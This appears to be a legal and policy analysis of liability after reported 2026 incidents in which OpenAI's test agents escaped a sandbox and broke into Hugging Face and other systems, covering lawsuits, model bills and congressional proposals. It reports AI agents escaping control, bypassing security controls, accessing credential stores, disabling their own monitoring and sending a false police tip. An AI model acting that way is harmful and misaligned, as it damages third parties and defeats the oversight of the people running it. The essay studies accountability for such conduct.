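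Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the attack. Its technical report has a section on how the company detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. California said in its later complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards.

The known harm was small for an attack by about 700 agents. They opened five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face also had to investigate and repair its systems.

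OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. By late September it had notified dozens of outside organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases agents had got around security controls, and in others they had posted unwanted material on websites. OpenAI also found 53 cases where agents had put users' images at unlisted addresses on image-hosting sites. It still considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe.

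Other developers disclosed similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed an intrusion by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

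### A developer acting through its own system

Here a developer ran a model on its own computers for its own research, and an outsider suffered the harm. This differs from the chatbot lawsuits, where a customer was using a product, and from most scenarios of catastrophic misuse, where a criminal directs the AI.

This takes away several of the developer's usual defences. The developer can't point to an attacker whose crime might break the chain of causation, or blame a user for violating the terms of service. Section 230 and the First Amendment have little bearing on a break-in.

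The model that drove the attack was neither on sale nor available to the public, so product liability law probably would not apply in the United States or the EU. Victims therefore have to rely mainly on older, more general law.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In this more familiar arrangement, a court could divide responsibility between the user, the company that supplied the agent and the developer of the model. OpenAI filled all three roles in the attack on Hugging Face.

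The closest match is van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical case of a computer worm that escapes from an AI company's test. In it, the researchers had asked their model to write a worm, whereas OpenAI's staff had asked for hacking only inside the test. That difference matters under any law that requires knowledge or intent.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Hugging Face had not sued by the end of September. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued instead, in San Francisco Superior Court. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

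LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a claimant treat a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice. Here that statute is the state's computer-crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it.

The main obstacle is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly." LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The events of May and June support that argument, but knowing that agents have left a sandbox is different from knowing that they are inside Hugging Face. A judge might require proof that OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in, or might accept that by restarting the tests on 7 July, OpenAI knowingly caused whatever the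 agents did next.

LASST also cites AB 316, which would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy but wouldn't help show what its staff knew. It is also unclear whether the agents' own reasoning would help. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to their company, but have no settled rule for software that writes down that it is doing something wrong.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must also have lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public on the attack. This argument has some support in a 2023 case, in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer under the same law because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy.

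LASST is seeking legal fees and court orders, not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Most of that is already illegal, and the word "knowingly" might mean the order would not cover another accidental escape. But a judge could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed the order. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

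### California's lawsuit

More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the incident. Florida had already sued the company in June over ChatGPT, and on 28 September it asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI two days later and sued it on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, says California's suit appeared to be the first by an American state over the incident.

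The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea that rogue AI was to blame. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

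*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, which distributes code that many programs depend on. Some agents allegedly reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, and others gained control of the OpenAI system that stores its passwords. The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many were this serious, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details.

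The state makes two claims. One is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river.

Governments have tried to extend public nuisance to many modern harms, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous in homes, and the companies later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products.

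California's case against OpenAI is in one way more traditional than either, because it concerns something OpenAI does on its own premises that escapes and harms outsiders, much like smoke from a factory. OpenAI can reply that several break-ins to separate private systems do not add up to an interference with a public right. The state answers that the tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. A judge might find that claim too speculative, since it is more about risk than about harm done so far.

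The other claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, partly concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says these assurances were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. To win on the assurances, the state would have to prove only that they were likely to deceive people, not what caused the attack.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance and change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. How much that comes to depends on what the court counts:

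| If each violation is | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| One loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| One agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| One misleading statement reaching one Californian | 1 million (for illustration) | $5 billion |

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. If the state can prove that OpenAI gave false assurances, they could therefore cost the company far more than the intrusions.

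OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the company's detailed reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps could weaken the state's request for an injunction, because a judge is less likely to order changes that a company has already made. The state will point out that in October OpenAI reported finding internal agents that could disable their own monitoring.

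The comparison with other labs is a weaker defence. Courts consider what an industry normally does but do not have to accept it as reasonable care. Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, held in 1932 that tugboat owners were at fault for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors carried them.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Neither lawsuit asks for compensation for Hugging Face. If the company sued, it would have three main options.

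| Claim | What it would have to show about OpenAI | Losses the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Injury and property damage, but seldom purely financial loss |
| Computer-crime statutes | Knowing or intentional access without permission | The costs of responding to an intrusion, among others |
| Strict liability | That the tests were abnormally dangerous | Mainly physical harm |

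Carelessness would be the easiest of these to prove. OpenAI had seen agents escape in May, and it restarted the tests two days after taking the compromised tool offline. It would struggle to argue that a longer pause was impractical, because it had paused another unreleased model that escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI also concludes in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. The company had a good reason to turn off any safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, since the test would otherwise measure nothing, but that reason does not apply to monitoring that only alerts staff.

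OpenAI would answer that the agents escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about. But escaped agents that are good at finding unknown flaws can be expected to break into something, so the general kind of harm was arguably foreseeable. OpenAI might do better to argue that Hugging Face's own security was partly at fault, which in California would reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

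Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor who criticised Illinois's immunity bill, thinks claimants can sometimes prove fault without explaining how a model works. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Courts have long been able to draw this inference when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness. A mass break-in from a supposedly sealed test looks like such an accident. OpenAI could respond that the other labs' incidents show it can happen to careful companies too. Hugging Face would hardly need the inference, because OpenAI has published so much about what went wrong. It would be more useful against a developer that published nothing, and the next company to lose control of its agents may well publish less after seeing how LASST used OpenAI's report.

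The larger problem with a negligence claim is that most of Hugging Face's losses were probably purely financial, such as the cost of investigators, staff time and replacing credentials. In 2019 California's supreme court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that tampering with its servers was property damage.

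The computer-crime statutes do cover some financial losses. California's lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it, and a federal law allows similar claims when losses reach $5,000. But Hugging Face would have the same difficulty as LASST in proving knowledge, and the federal law requires intentional access. Legislators wrote both laws with human hackers in mind. A company that carelessly lets its agents hack a stranger may therefore not be liable under the statutes, because it was only careless, or under negligence law, because the damage was only financial.

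Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The tests resemble the law's standard examples of strict liability more closely than ordinary AI development does, because few companies run them and the danger comes from something escaping, as with a wild animal. OpenAI also never transferred the model to anyone else, so the rule that usually protects makers of dangerous objects after a sale would not apply.

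Even so, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. This case supports his doubt, because better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the attack, and courts prefer negligence when reasonable care can control a risk. The tests also have a safety purpose, since they show what a model can do before the public gets it. Strict liability would make them more expensive, and developers might respond by testing less. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

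A more destructive escape would in some ways be easier to sue over. If the agents had entered a power grid's control systems, a danger Bonta raised when announcing the suit, and destroyed $600 million of equipment, the grid operator's negligence claim would be much stronger than in the earlier example of an attacker using a chatbot. The operator would have suffered ordinary property damage, and no criminal's decision would complicate the question of causation.

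### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its legal risks as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it warned that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims if they caused harm while acting for users. Reuters reported the warning on 30 September, the day after LASST sued OpenAI, in *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, it was uncertain who would be liable and whether Anthropic's contracts would protect it.

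Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

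Companies warn of every serious risk they can think of because investors can sue over one that a prospectus left out, so such warnings are not admissions of fault. But a person harmed by one of Anthropic's agents could use the filing to show that the company had foreseen that kind of harm. Anthropic's contracts would be little help if the victim, like Hugging Face, had never agreed to take part in the test.

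## New proposals for strict liability, July to December 2026

On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill, a draft with no legal force until a legislature adopts it, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A second model bill, also published in July, would bring frontier models under state product liability law. By early December, members of Congress had proposed their own liability rules and the Trump administration had endorsed lawsuits as a way to enforce AI safety, but none of the new federal proposals had become law.

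The institute had wanted strict liability since 2023. *FLI Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) proposed strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a rebuttable presumption of negligence for less capable ones. The 2026 bills included the first proposal but replaced the second with rules on defective products.

### A bill for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), or ARCH Act, declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil had wanted courts to reach this conclusion themselves but doubted that they would. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. They would have to show that a frontier model caused a catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

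- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Illinois's failed SB 3444 also set thresholds at 100 deaths and $1 billion, but it would have removed liability for negligence above them, whereas the ARCH Act adds strict liability. Under the ARCH Act, if a careful developer's model caused 99 deaths, the families would get nothing, because they would have to prove negligence. If it caused 100, the developer would owe damages for all of them. At Weil's figure of $10 million per life, the hundredth death would raise the damages from nothing to $1 billion, so the parties might spend years arguing over whether the model caused it.

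The bill also counts deaths from separate events if a single developer's models cause them within any 12 months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 suicides or fatal medical mistakes in a year. The developer would then be strictly liable for all of them, with no credit for the lives its chatbot saved, but the families would have to prove causation for each death.

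The infrastructure category has no minimum cost, so it would cover the earlier example of an attack that destroys $600 million of power grid equipment. It may also be the category most likely to apply. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) recounts an Axios report that officials at OpenAI and Anthropic were privately planning for a large-scale event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water.

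It is less clear which losses the developer would have to cover after such an attack. The bill refers to "all catastrophic harm", so the factories that lost income could argue that they are owed compensation. The developer would reply that strict liability for dangerous activities has traditionally covered only physical harm. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School concedes this limit in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), but thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects.

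The bill also leaves a gap on misuse. It bars a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but it does not mention the argument that a criminal caused the damage. A developer could still raise that argument, because courts require proximate cause even under strict liability. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), uses AI help with a biological weapon as an example of what the bill is meant to address, so a legislature that adopts the bill should state expressly that an attacker's crime is no defence.

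An accident during testing is a simpler case, because the bill covers development as well as release. The bill still would not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were far below the thresholds.

### Who would pay under the ARCH Act

Only frontier developers would pay under the bill, which defines them as companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work across at least two domains, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill applies the 10^26 threshold to the company's training history, although the institute's summary says that the model itself must have used that much computation. A small but dangerous model would therefore count if its developer had once trained a very large one, but not if the developer had used more efficient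 methods and never crossed the threshold.

If several frontier developers have worked on a model, the bill would let victims collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose one developer publishes a model, another trains it further to find security flaws, and a start-up builds the result into software that shuts down a region's hospitals. The victims could recover everything from either of the first two, which would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. The start-up would owe nothing under the bill, though the victims could still sue it for negligence. The bill also exempts customers, cloud providers, toolmakers, universities and ordinary users. Porcaro suggests instead that a company hosting a model and the person using it might share liability.

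A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes that any copy or derivative causes within five years of publication. Victims could sue up to six years after discovering their injury.

The five-year limit may not work as intended. The bill's general rule makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no time limit and no mention of foreseeability. The bill does not state that the rule on published weights replaces the general one. If both apply, a developer could still be liable after the five years, even in 2040.

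The ARCH Act would void any contract that requires someone else to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning cover what it owes. This is meant to stop developers from passing their liability to customers, who can do little to test or fix a model. But the ban covers promises by any "person other than a frontier AI developer" to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer, and liability insurers promise to indemnify and defend their policyholders. Read literally, the bill would make insurance against AI catastrophes unenforceable in the state's courts. The institute almost certainly did not intend this, and adding one sentence would fix it.

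Under the ARCH Act, victims could sue individually or as a group, and developers could not use their terms of service to force them into private arbitration. The state's Attorney General could seek up to $5 million per violation, or an unlimited sum if the catastrophe disrupted critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, but it is unclear what a court could forbid in advance, because the act sets no rules of conduct that a developer could break before the disaster. SB 1047, by contrast, would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases.

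The bill does not cap damages or require insurance, so it omits a large part of Weil's programme. It also has no equivalent of Weil's punitive damages for near misses.

### A bill for defective models

The second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* by Tsalidis, sets no minimum amount of harm. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would have to prove a defect under the state's existing law. A model's outputs would count as part of the product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway had let claims proceed over the design of the Character.AI app but not over the "ideas or expressions" in it. A state that adopted this bill would remove that distinction from its product liability law, although developers could still invoke the First Amendment.

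To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider three main things:

- whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped what the model was doing;
- whether the developer had reasonable security and safeguards, including protection against users who try to get around them;
- whether it had tested the model rigorously enough before release, with sufficiently independent testers.

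These factors resemble the evidence in a negligence case, so the bill would be only partly strict, but a developer that followed normal industry practice could still lose. Developers would also have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) stresses that developers alone control the design choices and testing that determine whether a model is safe.

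Under the model bill, a developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had altered the AI model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration had caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar exception, but a developer might benefit from it by never having considered that users could remove the safeguards. The model bill avoids this by treating a modification as foreseeable if the developer "should have known" that releasing the AI model would enable it.

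The bill would apply much more widely than to the small number of companies the institute says would be liable. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has crossed the 10^26 threshold or develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, whereas the ARCH Act requires both. A start-up that maintained its own copy of a capable open-weight model could therefore count as a manufacturer. The bill also expressly makes distributors and deployers liable if their own acts were a proximate cause of the harm, and it defines "deployer" to include anyone who uses the model.

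The two bills would lead to quite different lawsuits after an attack on the power grid.

| | Existing negligence law | ARCH Act | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grid operator must prove about the developer or model | The developer was careless | It is a frontier developer and its model caused the damage | The model was defective |
| Minimum harm | None | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | None |
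| Who else might pay | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | Other frontier developers that worked on the model | Distributors and deployers whose acts contributed |
| Would the rule cover an escape during testing? | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if state law requires a sale |

### Congress responds to the intrusions

The first bills after the Hugging Face attack were meant to prevent another one. In July Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to an article published by his office. The ARCH Act would let an Attorney General seek at most $5 million for an ordinary violation. But such fines normally go to the government, not to victims.

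On 3 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards and best practices for securing agents. These standards could help victims prove negligence, as Weil had said of the institute's voluntary standards in general.

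Senators discussed liability at a hearing on 30 September. The day before, Josh Hawley, who had sponsored the AI LEAD Act a year earlier, announced a new bill. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Hawley then introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

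Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Victims would therefore have to prove more under the new proposal than under the AI LEAD Act. The proposal could still help a company in Hugging Face's position, which neither negligence law nor the computer-crime statutes cover. Under a recklessness rule, a victim could point out that OpenAI had seen its agents escape in May and resumed the tests in July, and would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew where the agents would go next. The rule would be much less useful against a developer that had never looked for the danger.

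Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. Ohm said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support some claims, but warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for people. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, recommended embedding evaluators in AI companies during development and preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out as they work. These records would make it easier to trace what an agent had done, and victims could use them as evidence.

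Sam Altman of OpenAI declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing. The company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and was discussing safety legislation with both parties. Most of the Republicans who spoke were more worried about falling behind China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the panel's senior Democrat, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

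### The White House favours lawsuits

AI executives had signed such a commitment at the White House the day before the hearing. President Trump called it "morally binding". It listed controls and audits that companies should adopt. A claimant could not sue a company simply for breaking the commitment, but could cite it as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that in October the White House presented liability lawsuits as an alternative to new rules for keeping AI safe, and that experts warned American law might not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflicts over who would pay.

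The experts' warning is a serious problem for this policy, because lawsuits cannot enforce safety if victims have no claim. The policy also fits awkwardly with the White House's March framework, which would stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes. The two are compatible only if the administration means to hold developers responsible when their own agents act in unintended ways, but not when criminals use their models. Most of the feared biological weapons attacks would fall into the second group.

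Some incidents would give people little reason to sue. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications for the State Department and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam, so neither caused a measurable loss. Anthropic did not tell the governments concerned until months later. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all known incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair any damage. The order offers victims practical help without a court case, but it does not give them a right to compensation if a developer refuses.

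### New drafts from October to December

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Great American AI Act, which Trahan had co-written in June, left compensation to state law, a large omission that the CLAIM Act addressed. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

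Anthropic's draft bill addressed when the government may intervene, not who compensates victims. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported on 20 October that the company had presented lawmakers with a text limiting government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics objected that technology firms would be dictating acceptable body counts. Such a limit would make liability more important, because a developer could face a lawsuit over risks too small or too distant for the government to act on.

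In December another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The words "unintended actions" describe the Hugging Face attack well but fit misuse less well. If a criminal tricks a model into attacking a power grid, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

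| Proposal | Who would pay whom | For what | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Companies would pay the government | Breaking the bill's rules | Proposed |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October | Developers and operators would pay those harmed | Hacking by agents; Hawley described a recklessness standard | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act, October | Developers would pay third parties | Harm caused by their agents | Discussion draft |
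| SAFE AI Act, December | Developers would pay third parties | Their models' unintended actions | Discussion draft |

Europe's new product liability rules already make developers pay for some harm without proof of fault, but they don't cover businesses' losses or, probably, accidents during testing outside Europe. Supporters of reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive could fill both gaps with a rule like the ARCH Act's, which protects companies as well as individuals and applies from development onward.

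### Would strict liability make developers more careful?

Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. The Future of Life Institute says that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is held inside a developer's laboratory. Kahn notes that the rule might not work. One reason is the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer cannot pay the full damages it owes.

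In the earlier example, a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $300 million precaution halves that chance. If the developer is worth $500 billion and courts would find it negligent for skipping the precaution, taking the precaution saves it an expected $500 million, because a careful developer owes nothing under negligence law. The developer therefore spends the $300 million.

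If the state now adds the ARCH Act, the developer has to pay after a disaster even if it was careful. The precaution cuts its expected loss only from $500 million to $250 million, a saving that no longer covers the precaution's cost. The bill preserves negligence claims, but they do not restore the incentive to take the precaution, because being careful no longer spares the developer from liability.

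This calculation assumes that victims of a careless developer always win. If they could prove carelessness only half the time, negligence law would also give the developer only a $250 million incentive to take the precaution. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger the more a developer can hide. It was weaker against OpenAI because the company had published a detailed account of its own mistakes.

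### Companies that could not pay

Lawfare compares the possible damage to the about $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina, and says that no AI company could probably cover a catastrophe that large or larger by itself. Competition among developers makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because a company that slows down to be safer may lose its place to one that does not.

A possible remedy is to make other frontier developers share whatever the responsible company cannot pay, much as American nuclear operators already do. If a developer worth $25 billion caused $125 billion of damage and four larger developers split the rest equally, each would owe $25 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to watch one another's safety practices, but a careful company could lose billions because of a rival's mistake. The ARCH Act's joint liability is narrower and covers only developers that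 contributed to the same model.

Without compulsory insurance, strict liability could favor smaller developers, contrary to the related complaint that it would protect the largest laboratories from competition. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected damage is $100 million. A developer worth $500 billion bears all of that. One worth $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, so it bears an expected $2 million and has an advantage because the public bears the rest.

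Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but a newcomer might then be unable to afford the premium. Lawmakers cannot guarantee victims full compensation and also keep entry cheap for small companies with very dangerous models, unless someone else pays. The ARCH Act's computing threshold protects most start-ups, but the looser definition in the product liability bill does not.

### Open-weight releases

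Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer cannot monitor or correct other people's copies of a published model, yet the ARCH Act would leave it exposed to liability for at least five years. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk, and the developer earns little from each copy to offset it.

Supporters can answer that the bill would not affect most open-source software, because it applies only to frontier developers and only after a catastrophe. They can also say that a company should think harder before publishing a dangerous model it cannot correct. Altman said on a Politico podcast in October that powerful open-source models would bring "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", though OpenAI would gain commercially if its rivals published fewer such models.

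This answer does not address Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability gives a developer no credit for the attacks its model prevents. An American law would also do little about a foreign developer with no American assets to seize. Criminals could switch to that developer's models, while hospitals and small companies lost the domestic ones. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the rule to a few abilities, such as designing pathogens, where defenders have less need for an unrestricted copy of a model.

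### Developers that move into their customers' businesses

Kahn's last objection is that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The ARCH Act makes this more likely because the developer would be liable for how its customers use a model, while those customers would be exempt and could not agree to indemnify the developer.

Suppose a software company pays a developer $2 million a year for a model and builds it into an agent that manages power grids. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will cause $5 billion of damage, so the expected cost is $5 million a year. Under existing law, the developer might make the software company bear that cost by contract. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would have to charge at least $3 million more a year, stop selling to the company, or build its own grid agent and keep all the revenue.

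Direct control might sometimes be safer, since the developer knows its model best, but it could also leave a few AI laboratories running much of the economy. The developer has a less drastic option. The bill voids indemnities but does not forbid contracts that limit how customers use the model or require them to keep a human in charge. The product liability bill would put less pressure on the developer, since the software company would share the liability if its choices contributed to the damage.
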